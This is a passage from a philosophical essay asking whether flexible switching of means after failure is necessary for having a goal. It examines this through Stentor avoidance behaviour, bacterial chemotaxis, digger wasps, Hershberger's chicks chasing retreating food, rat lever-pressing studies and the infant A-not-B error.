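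Since the same grains produced different responses, Jennings concluded that the cell itself must have changed. He had already considered fatigue as an explanation in tests with milder stimuli. A weak jet of water made the cell contract once and then had no effect. But under stronger stimuli a cell could keep contracting for an hour or more, so a single contraction had hardly tired it.

In his summary, Jennings says that the organism "'tries' one method of action; if this fails, it tries another". He puts "tries" in quotation marks and adds in a footnote that he is not claiming the cell perceives any of this. But he does claim that each step depends on the failure of the earlier ones, and that the later steps are different methods, not stronger versions of the same one. This is switching rather than compensation, and it meets the switching criterion almost exactly. He also reports that the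 cell sometimes skips a step or changes the order, and that the effect soon wears off. After a quiet period, the cell apparently starts again with its mildest response.

It is less obvious which goal stays fixed while the means change. Bending lets the cell keep feeding where it is, while contracting stops it feeding. Leaving abandons the goal if that goal is to feed in that spot, but all three steps serve the goal of getting away from the irritant. The second description fits the criterion better, but we chose it knowing what the cell would do.

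### The 1967 replication

In 1967 two psychologists, Reynierse and Walsh, tried to reproduce these results and reported that the cells swam away soon after meeting the carmine, whatever the conditions. Biologists who studied such organisms came to regard the sequence as unreproducible. But Dexter, Prabakaran and Gunawardena (2019), in *A Complex Hierarchy of Avoidance Behaviors in a Single-Cell Eukaryote*, point out that Reynierse and Walsh could not obtain *Stentor roeselii* and used *Stentor coeruleus* instead, which strongly prefers to swim. Scientific American suggests that the two psychologists may not have thought the species mattered, because as behaviourists they expected differences in behaviour to come from the environment.

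The mistake shows why it would be wrong to infer from a missing sequence of responses that *Stentor coeruleus* lacks a goal that its relative has. A cell that swims off immediately has escaped the carmine, so its first response has not failed and it has no reason to try a second. To compare the two species by the switching criterion, an experimenter would have to stop *Stentor coeruleus* from swimming away and see what else it did.

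### Seventy cells and a coin toss

Dexter and colleagues obtained the right species from a pond at a golf club near Manchester. Carmine rarely had any effect on these cells, so the team used tiny polystyrene beads in water containing a little sodium azide, a poisonous preservative. They released the beads in pulses from a fine glass needle held near each cell, usually giving another pulse once the cell seemed to have settled. They made 57 video recordings on 18 days and observed about 70 cells.

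All the responses Jennings described appeared, but few cells went through the whole series. Of the 44 cells that detached, 11 simply contracted and left after the first pulse. To test for a typical order, Dexter and colleagues looked at the cells that both contracted and showed at least one of the two milder responses, bending or changing the beat of the cilia. There were also 44 of these, and in 40 of them a milder response came first. If the order had been random, the expected number would have been 22, with a standard deviation of √44/2, or about 3.3. The observed 40 is (40 − 22)/3.3, or about 5.4, standard deviations above that.

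In the study, all 44 cells that detached had contracted first. This may be weaker evidence for switching than it looks because, according to Jennings, the cell breaks its foot loose by contracting violently. Some of the contractions before detachment may therefore have been part of leaving, not an earlier method that had failed. The 40 cells that tried something milder before contracting are better evidence for switching.

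The choice between staying and leaving had a surprisingly simple pattern. Suppose that after each contraction a cell detaches with probability *p* and otherwise stretches out again. The proportion still attached after *k* contractions is then

(1 − *p*)*ᵏ*

Dexter and colleagues fitted this curve to their data and found that the proportion fell exponentially at a rate of 0.689 per contraction. This gives *p* = 1 − e^(−0.689), or 0.50, the same as a fair coin toss. Of the 44 cells, 25 left after one contraction and another 9 after two.

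However, the curve includes only the cells that eventually left, which makes detachment look more likely than it was. About 26 others were still attached when the recordings ended, including one that had contracted 13 times and another that had contracted 20 times. If every contraction carried an even chance of leaving, only about one cell in 8,000 would stay through 13 of them, so some cells probably detached much more readily than others.

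If a coin toss roughly describes even the cells that left, it complicates the comparison with trying and failing. A cell that had contracted ten times in vain would be no more likely to leave than one that had contracted once, whereas we would expect a person to lose patience. The coin toss also fits poorly with Jennings's description, in which the cell stays in its tube longer and longer before it leaves. But the switching criterion as stated does not require impatience, because a cell that drops its present response at random while the irritation continues will sooner or later try something else.

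A more serious worry is that failure may not cause the change at all. Dexter and colleagues acknowledge that they could not tell whether a cell was reacting to the arrival of a pulse, its length, or azide building up over several pulses. If azide was building up, the irritant was getting stronger, and the later responses may just be how the cell reacts to a strong irritant. The cell would then resemble a heat pump under the droop method, where a bigger gap turns on the backup heater. An experimenter could test this with pairs of cells. The beads would stop for a while whenever the first cell bent, and the second cell would receive the same pulses at the same times regardless of what it did. If failure matters, the second cell should start contracting sooner, even though both cells received the same amount of irritant.

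### Bacteria that change direction at random

*E. coli* is a simpler case. It alternates between straight runs, which last about a second, and random tumbles, which last only a fraction of a second. It cannot steer towards food, but it compares the current concentration of an attractive chemical with the concentration a few seconds ago, and delays its next tumble if the concentration has risen.

A bacterium that chooses every direction at random can still drift gradually towards food if its runs towards the food last slightly longer than its runs away. For example, a bacterium might swim only up or down a channel, always at the same speed, with as many runs up as down. If its runs up, towards the food, last 8% longer than its runs down, it spends 1.08/(1.08 + 1), or 52%, of its swimming time going up. Lee and McShea measured about the same proportion in their channel.

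When the attractive chemical binds to receptors on the bacterium's surface, it weakens an internal signal that causes tumbling. A slower chemical change to the receptors then restores the signal. The bacterium therefore responds to an increase but adapts to a steady level, so it tumbles about as often in a uniformly rich place as in a uniformly poor one.

Roughly speaking, a bacterium changes direction when things get worse, but it also tumbles when nothing is wrong, and it makes most of its progress by postponing tumbles when things are getting better. Whether it switches means depends on how we describe it. If every direction is a different means of reaching food, the bacterium switches about once a second. If running and tumbling is its means, it has only one and never replaces it, like the homeostat stepping through its settings. The locked door raised the same difficulty, but there we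 could at least appeal to what the woman thought she was doing, and we have nothing similar to settle which description of the bacterium is right.

### Does the cell have a goal that the wasp lacks?

The switching criterion is supposed to be necessary for having a goal, but not sufficient. If we apply it to single acts, *Stentor* meets it when avoiding irritating beads, but some wasps don't when trying to get a cricket underground. *Stentor* could then have the goal of getting away from the beads, while those wasps would not have the goal of getting the cricket into the nest.

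Requiring a change of strategy would also divide wasps that had behaved the same way until the first one broke out of the routine. Ten of Brockmann's wasps would have had the goal of getting the prey into the burrow, but the twelve that repeated the visit fifteen times might not have had it.

A defender of the criterion might reply that the twelve wasps could eventually have switched, since a wasp that repeats the visit forty times might drop it on the forty-first. That is true, but it makes the criterion very hard to apply. An observer who has watched forty failures still doesn't know whether the wasp has a goal, and the answer seems to depend on something unrelated to what the wasp is doing now.

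Another reply is to accept the result and say that our intuitions are wrong. We may credit the wasp with a goal because she has eyes and legs and feeds her young, and withhold one from the cell because we can barely see it. Intuitions about the wasp are unreliable. Keijzer cites an experiment by Barrett and Johnson in which people stopped seeing moving shapes as alive once they controlled the display themselves. He suggests that the *Sphex* story works the same way, because the wasp stops seeming like an agent when the experimenter can make her repeat herself at will. If so, the feeling that she has no goal is partly a reaction to Fabre's control over her and is poor evidence for the criterion.

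The wasp's behavior gives us good reason, beyond intuition, to say that she is trying to provision the nest. She retrieves the prey from wherever the experimenter puts it, takes it in when the interference stops, and brings more or less food depending on what she finds in the nest. This evidence applies just as well to a wasp that repeats the visit fifteen times, so the wasp seems to count against the criterion when we apply it act by act.

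She doesn't refute the version that requires only that a system be able to switch strategies in some of its activities. Wasps and *Stentor* both satisfy that version, and an ordinary thermostat still fails it. But this version no longer gives us any information about the wasp's behaviour at the burrow. A defender who adopts it has to admit that a rigid act can still serve a goal, and must then explain why flexibility in other activities should make the difference.

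### Starting and stopping on a marker

In *Mistakes in action*, Hill, Oderberg and colleagues (2025) offer an account of goal-directed behaviour in which we should expect rigid errors. They argue that organisms usually respond to markers, which are physical signs of the things that matter to them, rather than to those things directly. Their main example is blood clotting. Its goal is to prevent dangerous blood loss, but no part of the blood detects an injury as such. Platelets, the cell fragments that start a clot, respond to a short repeated sequence of amino acids in collagen, a protein that an injury normally exposes. The same sequence can be present on a fatty plaque inside an uninjured artery, where the platelets then start a clot that may block the artery.

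Markers also end behaviour. An animal stops eating partly because its stomach is stretched, although the goal is to nourish its tissues. Nutrients take hours to reach the tissues, so an animal that kept eating until they arrived would overeat badly.

Hill and colleagues define a marker by its relation to an organism, a goal and an environment. The organism's behaviour is directed at some object for the sake of the goal. The marker is a feature of that object, or something systematically associated with it, that the organism could use to achieve the goal. Because the association can break down, the organism can make mistakes. A clot in an uninjured artery is a mistake only in relation to the goal of preventing blood loss, so it would be odd to treat it as evidence that clotting has no goal.

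We can extend this account to the digger wasp. Prey that she has just laid at the entrance is a marker for going down to look, and prey still lying there when she comes up is a marker for pulling it in. When Fabre moved the cricket, he removed the second marker, and this led the wasp to restore the first by dragging the cricket back to the entrance. The account fits Brockmann's last trial well, because the wasps always took the prey in when it was where they had left it. It can also accommodate the wasps that broke out of the cycle, because Hill and colleagues allow organisms to acquire new markers through experience.

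The account handles some failures better than others. A lamp beside a thermostat is like a plaque in an artery, because it produces a reading that normally indicates a warm room. When the boiler is dead, the reading correctly shows that the room is cold, but the thermostat has no means of warming it. The repeating wasp is closer to the lamp case, since she can drag a cricket into a hole, but something has interfered with the signs she relies on to know when to do it. She is therefore a poor example of an agent with no other means, though people usually present her as one.

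Hill and colleagues do not assume that whatever stops an action must respond to whether the action has worked, and they think clotting is unlikely to stop that way. If a system can be goal-directed without detecting success, it can presumably be goal-directed without detecting failure. A system that doesn't detect failure can't change its strategy in response, so on this account the first premise of the thermostat argument is false, at least for living things.

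The account gives critics of the criterion only limited support, however, because Hill and colleagues separate being goal-directed from having a goal and describe only the first. Someone could accept all they say about clotting and still deny that blood has goals. Their definition of a marker also mentions behaviour directed at a goal, so we have to know that there is a goal before we can identify the markers. In the cases they discuss, they identify the goal from what an organism needs to survive. This works for clotting and for feeding young, but not for a thermostat, which has no survival needs.

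### Does a goal explain anything that the mechanism doesn't?

Many biologists would object that cells have goals only in a manner of speaking. *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization* (Bourrat and Barron, 2026) describes a common distinction between teleology, actually having a goal, and teleonomy, acting as if one had a goal. On the cautious view, a bacterium that "seeks" food is only acting as if it had a goal.

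Bourrat and Barron ask two questions about any such description. One is whether the system is a candidate for having a goal at all. It is a candidate if it could be moved elsewhere in its normal environment and still maintain itself and reproduce, without anyone fitting it back into a particular position. Most whole organisms, including free-living cells, pass this test, but genes and typical organs fail. Wasps, *Stentor* and *E. coli* should therefore all be candidates, however rigid or flexible their behavior is. The clotting system presumably would not be, although Hill and colleagues treat it as a model of goal-directedness.

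Bourrat and Barron also ask whether mentioning a goal improves the explanation. They think it can, because such explanations are often shorter than a full account of the mechanism and can suggest hypotheses about how something works. But they warn that it can also hide important details and lead to wrong conclusions.

Attributing a goal to the bacterium adds very little to the explanation of its behaviour. The rule about postponing tumbles is short and explains why the bacterium drifts towards food. It also explains behaviour we would mispredict if we assumed the bacterium was seeking food, such as why half of its new directions take it away from the food and why it keeps tumbling in the richest part of the water. Bennett's complaint about the thermostat applies almost unchanged.

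*Stentor* is harder to judge because nobody has worked out the mechanism. Dexter and colleagues suspect the cell's electrically excitable membrane and the layer beneath it, but they leave open how the cell produces something so close to a fair coin toss. They present Jennings's experiments as evidence of agency, by which they mean a cell's capacity to make decisions. Jennings's opponent Jacques Loeb insisted that life was merely physical chemistry. Someone who shares his view today could object that Dexter and colleagues model the decision to leave as a single fixed probability. Nobody says that a radioactive atom decides to decay, though it also has a fixed probability of decaying in the next minute, however long it has lasted.

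The comparison is fair only for the last step of the series. An atom does not go through milder changes first, and no change in its surroundings would stop it halfway. According to Jennings, *Stentor* may stop at any point once the irritant has gone, and it produces similar series in response to carmine, various chemicals and changes in the saltiness of the water. Describing this behavior as avoiding harm groups these cases together and correctly predicts that the series will end when the harm does. However, these irritants may all act on the cell through one simple pathway, and the description would then lose much of its value.

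The goal description is most useful for the wasp. Digging, stinging, dragging prey up a slope and checking how much food remains have little in common as movements, but together they produce a well-stocked nest. Bennett's unity condition would therefore place the wasp, including the one that repeated her inspection forty times in Fabre's experiment, well above *Stentor* and the bacterium.

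## Chicks chasing retreating food and rats pressing levers

Hershberger (1986), in *An approach through the looking-glass*, put hungry chicks in an alley where they could reach their food only by walking away from it. Most ran after it instead, and some were still chasing it after a hundred trials. The experiment later became a test case in a dispute about whether animals act on beliefs and desires.

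Psychologists in that dispute use "goal-directed" more strictly than Nagel did. Okasha points out that Nagel would count an insect flying towards a light as goal-directed, whereas researchers on animal minds use the same insect as an example of mere instinct. For them, behaviour is goal-directed only if it comes from something like a belief and a desire. An animal can therefore fail their tests and still have a goal in Nagel's wider sense.

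### A food cup that moved twice as far as the chick

Photocells tracked each chick along the alley, and a motor moved the food cup in the same direction as the chick. For 20 chicks the cup moved twice as far as they did. If such a chick starts at a distance *d* from the cup and walks a distance *x* towards it, the cup moves 2*x*, so the gap becomes

*d* + 2*x* − *x* = *d* + *x*

Each step the chick takes toward the cup widens the gap by the length of the step. If the chick walks away instead, the cup follows at twice the chick's speed and catches up when the chick has walked a distance equal to the starting gap. From the nearest starting point, 7.6 cm from the cup, the chick had to walk 7.6 cm away from it to reach the food.

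Another 20 chicks served as controls. For them, the cup moved half as far as the chick did, so the gap shrinks to *d* − *x*/2 and a chick that walks towards its food reaches it after covering twice the original distance. In each set of 20, half the chicks saw only the cup move. The others stood inside a long box that moved with the cup, so everything they could see moved.

The chicks had little experience of walking because they had grown up in small cages inside a container that was lit for five minutes an hour. When they were four days old, Hershberger put each one beside a stationary cup 20 times and let it eat, and he repeated this five times the next day. This taught them to eat from the cup but not how to reach it. He then gave them ten test trials a day for ten days, with one reminder of the stationary cup before each session after the first. A chick had a minute to reach the cup and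 could eat for five seconds if it did. After four successes in a row, it started from further away.

The chicks reached the food on these percentages of test trials:

| | Cup moved twice as far as the chick | Cup moved half as far |
|---|---|---|
| Everything visible moved | 22% | 94% |
| Only the cup moved | 35% | 99% |

On the last day Hershberger also turned the tracking off and gave every chick ten trials with a stationary cup. All four groups reached it at least 96% of the time. The chicks that had failed so often were evidently hungry and could walk to food. The controls show that a moving cup was not much of an obstacle in itself, so the chicks failed because the direction was reversed.

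Hershberger had predicted this from Powers's theory. A chick normally approaches food by negative feedback, but in the reversed alley each step toward the food widens the gap, which prompts another step. This creates a runaway like the one in Ashby's homeostat after Ashby reversed a connection. Hershberger accepts that chicks could in principle reorganize themselves, as the homeostat did, if they lived long enough, but he saw no sign of it in ten days.

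### Chicks that improved and then got worse

Individual chicks differed widely from the averages. Of the ten chicks for which everything moved at double distance, five never got beyond the nearest starting point, and these five reached the food on fewer than one trial in ten. The more active of the five chased the cup until it reached the end of the alley and the light went out. Hershberger then put them back at the start, sometimes five times in one trial, and they chased it again.

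The chicks that saw only the cup move did much better at first. All but one of them managed four successes in a row from the furthest starting point, 53 cm from the cup. A piece of glitter tape on the wall marked the spot where chick and cup would meet, and because the wall stayed still, a chick could walk to the tape, turn round and eat. But with practice each chick began to turn too early, before the cup had caught up, and then drove the cup away by chasing it. Every chick in the group got worse, and by the ninth day they were doing worse than the chicks for which everything moved.

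Some chicks also changed tactics. A chick would walk slowly away from the cup, pecking at the wall, and then spin round and lunge at the cup. Hershberger thought these chicks had begun to treat the cup as prey they had to outmanoeuvre. He may be reading too much into the pecking, but the lunge was certainly different from a plain chase. If he is right, these chicks met the switching criterion even though their results went "from bad to worse", because the criterion doesn't require the new means to be any better.

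One chick, No. 3, solved the problem in the harder condition, where everything moved. It succeeded on 54 of its last 60 trials and averaged about ten seconds on the last day. It faced the side wall with its head up and sidestepped along the alley until the glitter tape above the cup was straight in front of it. Then it lowered its head and ate. If it looked down too early, it chased the cup away like any other chick, but it soon stopped chasing and went back to sidestepping. Hershberger says its most difficult task was "keeping his eye off the food cup", and compares it to a typist whose keys are mislabeled and who does well as long as she doesn't look at them.

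Hershberger plays down this success because the chick still ran after the cup whenever its head was down. He says that it had reorganized its task and not itself. That matters for Powers's theory, but I don't think it matters for the switching criterion, because Chick No. 3 stopped using a means that had failed and found another that nobody had taught it. Similarly, a woman who goes round to the back door has changed strategy, even if she would still turn the front door's handle the same way.

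The other chicks in No. 3's group had been raised and trained the same way and were just as hungry. One of them, No. 6, also began to sidestep, but it became afraid of the cup after being struck by it several times. It would be very odd to say that only No. 3 had the goal of eating, since practically all the chicks walked straight to the food once the cup stood still. The lack-of-ability reply fits these chicks better than the thermostat, because we have independent evidence that they wanted the food.

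Other experiments suggest that the chicks may have failed because they could not walk away from the food while looking at it from close by. Regolin, Vallortigara and Zanforlin (1995) tested chicks on detours, in which an animal has to go round an obstacle to reach a goal. The chicks succeeded when the barrier largely hid the goal and the goal was far away. Chick No. 3 likewise succeeded by not looking at the cup. The two cases are not quite the same, because the goal in the detour experiments was the chick's cagemates, which it could hear as well as see. Regolin and colleagues therefore allow that such cues may have guided the chicks round the barrier, without the kind of understanding a primate might have.

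### What the chicks would have to believe

In *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away* (1995), the psychologists Heyes and Dickinson defend a standard they proposed in 1990. By this standard, we should explain an animal's act by its intentions only if experiments show that the act depends on both a belief that it will bring about some outcome and a desire for that outcome. The belief and desire must also combine rationally. An experimenter can test for the belief by changing what the act brings about, and for the desire by changing how much the animal wants the outcome.

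Hershberger's chicks appear to fail the first test. If a chick runs to the cup because it believes that running will get it food, then many trials in which running drives the food away should weaken that belief, and the chick should stop running. Most of the chicks kept running, so on this argument, they didn't run because of a belief about the effects of running.

There is independent evidence that chicks' approach doesn't depend on such a belief. Newly hatched chicks that have only ever been force-fed can't have learned that approaching food gets them food, but they still approach and peck at a lit key if the light has regularly come on before food.

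Hershberger had described the same behaviour in terms of intention. On his account, the chick intends to see the food cup loom larger, and its legs automatically do whatever normally produces that view. The chick can choose what to approach but not the steps that would get it there. He and Heyes and Dickinson could agree about almost everything that happens inside the chick. They differ over whether an intention has to include a belief about means, and someone who thinks it doesn't can say that the chick has a goal but pursues it rigidly.

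### An unnatural alley

The philosopher Colin Allen and the biologist Marc Bekoff replied to the 1990 paper. According to Heyes and Dickinson, Allen and Bekoff objected that no single experiment can refute a claim about what an animal believes, because we can always revise some other assumption instead. They also complained that these tests neglect an animal's evolutionary history and natural surroundings.

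The second complaint applies easily to the chicks. Outside a laboratory, walking towards something practically always brings it nearer than standing still would, and nothing edible approaches at double speed when a chick retreats. A chick therefore has little reason to question the rule that walking towards food brings it closer. Its failure in the alley might show that it can't revise this one very reliable assumption, without casting doubt on its desire for food or most of its beliefs.

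Allen and Bekoff added that the chicks did get food on about 30% of their trials, which might be often enough to sustain a belief that approaching works. People also keep believing in methods that work less often than that.

Heyes and Dickinson answer that they never claimed one experiment could settle the matter, and they had already given an example of how an experimenter could go wrong. Suppose hungry rats have learned to press a lever for sugar solution, and the experimenter makes them thirsty instead of hungry. Their desire for the solution should change, so if their pressing doesn't, the experimenter might conclude that they don't press out of desire. But Dickinson and his colleague Dawson had found that the pressing does change if the rats have already drunk the solution while thirsty. Without that experience, they apparently don't know what it is worth to a thirsty rat. So Heyes and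 Dickinson, whose own tests are in dispute, are giving a laboratory version of the lack-of-ability reply.

Heyes and Dickinson answer that the 30% figure misdescribes how animals behave when an act cancels a reward. They show the record of one pigeon over 40 trials. The bird had learned that a small visual signal preceded food, and pigeons tend to peck at such signals. The experimenters then withheld the food whenever the bird pecked. At first it pecked on every trial and got nothing, so the signal stopped predicting food and the pecking died out. Once the bird stopped pecking, food followed the signal again, and the pecking came back. The record shows two full cycles, and Heyes and Dickinson say such cycles often continue indefinitely. The bird resumes pecking just after not pecking has brought food, which is the opposite of what we would expect if it believed that pecking brings food.

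This is a strong reply for the pigeon, and it also fits the chicks that saw only the cup move. Those chicks learned to walk to the tape, and their success there seems to have led them to turn to the food too soon. The reply fits the five worst chicks poorly, because they hardly ever reached the food and so had little success to relapse from. Heyes and Dickinson deny that animals in such experiments simply fail to discover that withdrawal works, but that failure seems to me the most likely explanation for those five chicks.

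Heyes and Dickinson argue that natural selection tends to make behaviour fit an animal's natural surroundings whether or not the animal reasons. An automatic approach and an intelligent one look the same there, and we can tell them apart only where the usual rules fail. They also worry that appeals to ecology will make any claim about animal minds impossible to refute. They ask under what conditions we would withdraw such a claim, since people readily explain even the movements of sunflowers by intentions.

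I think they are right that we need unusual conditions to tell the two apart. But the alley then shows how a chick approaches food, which is a separate matter from whether it is after food. In *Making sense of animals*, Hurley defends a middle position, that animals can occupy "islands of practical rationality", with reasons for acting that hold only in particular contexts. A chick might have such a reason for walking to food in an ordinary yard and still fail when the alley is reversed.

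Allen (1995), in *Intentionality*, objects more generally to fixing the criteria in advance. People once identified gold by its colour, density and hardness, but defining gold by those properties would have been premature before anyone had compared many samples and understood their atomic structure. He thinks we should likewise treat definitions of intentionality as rough ways of sorting cases, which we may revise after further comparison. In the terms used for the switching criterion, Allen advises starting with evidential conditions and waiting before calling any of them constitutive. Heyes and Dickinson come fairly close to this view when they stress the practical value of their tests over the tests' logical force.

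### Does the rat still want the pellet?

Laboratory work on goal-directed action mostly uses rats and levers. Okasha describes two criteria Dickinson later gave for separating a goal-directed action from a habit. The action must be sensitive to whether its outcome is currently a goal for the animal and to the causal relation between the action and the outcome.

The usual test of the first is outcome devaluation. Christopher Adams and Dickinson published the classic experiment in 1981. Hungry rats pressed a lever to earn one kind of food pellet and received a second kind regardless of what they did. Then, with the rats away from the lever, the experimenters let them eat one of the two kinds and injected them with lithium chloride to make them ill. One group became ill after eating the kind they had worked for, and the other after eating the free kind. Finally, all the rats got the lever back,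 but pressing it now produced nothing.

The rats that had come to dislike the earned pellets pressed less than those that had come to dislike the free ones. Both groups had pressed the same lever, eaten the same two foods and been ill, so the difference must come from which food the illness had made them dislike. The experimenters withheld the pellets in the final test so that no rat could press, taste a pellet it now disliked and stop for that reason alone. The rats had also never been ill after pressing, so they had to combine two things they had learned separately, that pressing brings these pellets and that these pellets are no longer worth having.

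The second criterion has a test called contingency degradation. A press is worth making only if food is more likely with it than without it, and we can write the difference as

Δ*P* = *P*(food | press) − *P*(food | no press)

Suppose that a press brings a pellet 5% of the time and that no pellets come otherwise. Then Δ*P* is 0.05. If the experimenter then adds free pellets, so that the chance of food is also 5% when the rat does nothing, pressing works as often as before, but Δ*P* is zero and the rat gains nothing by pressing. A rat that is sensitive to the causal relation will press less often. In Hershberger's alley, Δ*P* for approaching the cup was negative, because a chick that approached was less likely to eat than one that walked away.

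A household thermostat does well on the first test. If someone turns the dial down to 5 degrees, a warm room is no longer its goal state and it stops calling for heat. Its output follows the current value of the outcome, although it doesn't have to combine things it learned separately, as the rat does. It fails the second test completely, because it keeps calling for heat when the boiler is broken and the call has no effect.

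Neither test measures whether the animal finds a new means to its goal. In a devaluation test, the rat passes by pressing less because it no longer wants what the lever used to provide, not because pressing has failed. In contingency degradation, the rat passes by giving up an act that has become pointless, and it doesn't have to try anything else. The nearest thing to switching is a version that Okasha describes, in which the experimenter suddenly makes the food depend on a different action and the animal has to learn this. But the experimenter has supplied the second means, and the animal needs only to discover which of the available acts now produces food.

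So a rat could pass both tests and still have no alternative if the lever jammed. Chick No. 3 showed the opposite combination. It found a new way to the cup, but whenever it looked down, it ran uselessly after the cup.

Okasha thinks the causal criterion is too strict, because an animal might act on belief-like and desire-like states without being able to learn how its rewards depend on its actions. He prefers to call behaviour goal-directed when it is so flexible, complex and apparently intelligent that no other explanation is feasible, though he admits that this is vaguer. He treats flexibility as a sign that simpler explanations have failed, and doesn't suggest that having a goal consists in being flexible.

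### Habits and long training

Adams reported in 1982 that the effect of devaluation depends on how long the rats have trained. Rats that had made 100 rewarded presses cut back when the pellets lost their value, but rats that had made 500 pressed about as much as rats that still liked the pellets. The usual interpretation is that rats first press the lever to get the pellet, and that pressing then becomes a habit, triggered by the sight of the lever whatever the pellet is worth. *Two kinds of purposive action* describes a common division of behaviour that would group such a press with reflexes, as a response that associations explain, even though the animal originally learned it for a reward.

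An overtrained rat is a difficult case for anyone who infers goals from behaviour. It presses the lever just as it did in the first week, and pressing would still produce pellets if the experimenter hadn't turned off the supply. Only devaluing the pellets shows that the pressing no longer depends on the rat wanting them. The rat still has goals, since it avoids the pellets that made it ill, but that preference no longer affects this one action.

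Overtraining produces habits less reliably than textbooks once suggested, at least in people. In 2018 Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported five experiments in which they tried and failed to make people's responses habitual by training them for longer. Eva Pool and colleagues published a joint experiment by four laboratories in 2022, with the methods registered in advance, and found no overall effect of the amount of training. An exploratory analysis suggested that training did produce habits in people under little stress, while more stressed people responded habitually from early on, but this needs a separate test.

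The evidence from rats is stronger, although their habits, too, are easier to undo than the word suggests. Mark Bouton and colleagues found in 2020 that unexpected food could make a habitual response sensitive to devaluation again. *Agency* (2024) extends this idea into a general theory. It treats actions as nested control systems in which a learned act that becomes habitual runs automatically until an unpredicted change in context, or a change in emotional state, returns it to voluntary control, and the agent has to reconsider both means and ends.

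If that is right, failure could be one thing that ends a habit, since a lever that stops working is an unpredicted change. A habitual act would then be rigid only until it stopped working, when it would become open to revision. It would also be risky to conclude from one devaluation test that an act has permanently lost its goal, because the result may depend on how surprising the rat's other recent experiences were.

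### Variation when the reward stops

When an experimenter stops rewarding a response altogether, a procedure called extinction, the animal gradually stops responding, but its behaviour usually becomes more variable first. In a 1951 experiment, Joseph Antonitis rewarded rats with food for poking their noses anywhere along a horizontal slot half a metre long. While the food kept coming, their pokes settled into a narrow part of the slot. The pokes spread out when the food stopped and narrowed again when it returned.

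This looks like the beginning of switching, and the standard devaluation test would probably miss it. Researchers also deliver no food during that test, but they usually count only lever presses. A rat that gave up on the lever and began to gnaw at the food tray would be recorded only as pressing less.

The increase follows a pattern. Allen Neuringer and colleagues reported in 2001 on rats that had earned food with short sequences of responses on two levers and a key. When the food stopped, the rats produced previously rare sequences more often, but their most common sequences remained the most common. They mostly went on doing what had worked and occasionally did something very different. The researchers pointed out that this mixture is sensible for an animal that has lost its food supply, since the old method may start working again and the animal may find a new one.

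However, the variation can be useful for getting food without being an attempt to get it. Reward makes behaviour more uniform, so removing the reward might let behaviour become more varied again even if the rat isn't looking for a solution. Or natural selection may have favoured animals that become restless when food stops. Heyes and Dickinson insist on this distinction when they say the rationality that matters belongs to the individual's psychology, not to the evolutionary process.

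It would also be too strict to require that each new response be a considered guess about where the food has gone, since the man with the large set of keys was choosing at random too. His fumbling is connected to the door because he started when he found it locked and will stop when it opens. The rats' variation is somewhat similar, since it begins when the food stops and shrinks when the food comes back. But the same is true of the homeostat's variation, and rats eventually give up, while the homeostat does not.

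An experimenter could investigate further with devaluation, by training two groups of rats on the long slot, making one group averse to the pellets, and then stopping the food for both. The averse rats would poke less often, so the experimenter would need to compare how widely each group spreads a given number of pokes. If the spread grew equally in both groups, the variation would seem to be a side effect of missing rewards. If it grew much more in the rats that still wanted the pellets, that would be some evidence that they were looking for another way to get them, although hunger might also just make a rat more agitated.

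## Infants and patients who repeat a failed response

A ten-month-old who has found a toy in one box several times will often search that box again, even though she has just watched someone hide the toy in another. In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, Barandiaran and Rama use this mistake to test a new account of goal-directed behaviour. The account is the fullest recent version of the idea that a goal must be evident in how an agent responds to failure. It implies that anything that would repeat a failed act forever is not acting for a goal. Barandiaran and Rama think the infant is trying to get the toy, even though she also repeats a failed act.

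### From starting an act to ending it

Barandiaran and Rama object to defining a system's goal as whatever state it settles into, because then no system could fail and the main goal of every living thing would be to die. To allow for failure, they look at how an act starts, how the agent adjusts it and how it ends.

For an act to be aimed at a goal, the goal has to shape it from the start or from some later point. If a man walking down the street comes across a 50-euro note, he was not walking in order to find it, but he bends down in order to pick it up.

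The agent must be able to adjust an act to suit the goal while carrying it out. A woman walking to a shop compensates for gusts of wind and loose stones, and if the road is closed, she takes a different one. Barandiaran and Rama use "compensation" for what Nagel called persistence and "alternative strategies" for what he called plasticity. They reserve "persistence" for trying again after a failure, which is close to its everyday sense.

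To have a goal, an agent must be disposed to stop and move on to something else when it succeeds, and to give up or try again in a way that is sensitive to the goal when it fails. It doesn't have to do all of these things on every occasion, so a falcon that catches a sparrow on its first dive still qualifies.

### Knocking on a door and pulling an empty trigger

A darts player who misses may throw slightly higher next time, which Barandiaran and Rama call adjustment. Someone who can't find a drink at home may go to a shop. They call this a surrogate strategy, and it is a clear case of switching. They accept that these labels depend on how closely we look, as in the case of the woman who leaned on her front door.

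Repeating the same act is harder to classify. Sometimes the goal requires repetition, as when a visitor knocks several times or a decorator applies several coats of paint. By contrast, Barandiaran and Rama's examples of blind repetition are a faulty washing machine that keeps running the same programme, a person who compulsively checks a locked door, and a soldier in shock who keeps pulling the trigger of an empty machine gun. Other acts look repetitive but serve a new goal. For example, a customer whose bank card fails may swipe it again to find out whether the card or the machine is faulty.

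Besides switching means, they accept abandoning the goal as a response to failure. Merely stopping isn't enough, because an engineer could build a machine that stops after a failure, or records it, with no further effect. An agent that really abandons a goal is left with a feeling such as frustration, regret or relief, and turns to another goal that makes sense given the old one.

This fits their view that goals are nested. In their example, someone at a party wants ginger ale and looks in the refrigerator, the pantry, a shop and finally a café. If the café had none either, she might settle for iced tea, because she wanted the ginger ale partly to quench her thirst and partly to feel at ease with the other guests. Giving up on the ginger ale is a change of strategy for reaching those larger goals. But the largest goal is to maintain oneself, and an agent that has run out of ways to do that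 has no larger goal to pursue instead. The same problem arose with the homeostat's outermost loop.

Barandiaran and Rama don't make it entirely clear how much switching they require. They say all the possibilities they list are necessary when taken together, which suggests an agent must be able to use an alternative strategy. But in their summary they require compensation *or* alternative strategies, and a thermostat meets the first condition when it compensates for an open window.

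The thermostat's response to a dead boiler is also hard to classify. It would stop signalling for heat if the room warmed up, but would otherwise continue forever. This makes it less like the washing machine than like a visitor who keeps knocking until someone opens the door. Barandiaran and Rama would probably deny that endless knocking is goal-directed. They would deny that the thermostat has a goal of its own in any case, because its designers assigned the goal, so their verdict doesn't depend only on how it responds to failure.

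### Looking for the toy in the wrong place

Psychologists call the infant's mistake the A-not-B error, and it is usually associated with Jean Piaget. An experimenter shows the infant a toy, hides it at place A and lets her find it. After at least three rounds, the experimenter hides the toy at place B while she watches, makes her wait a few seconds and then lets her search. Infants between about 8 and 12 months often still search at A.

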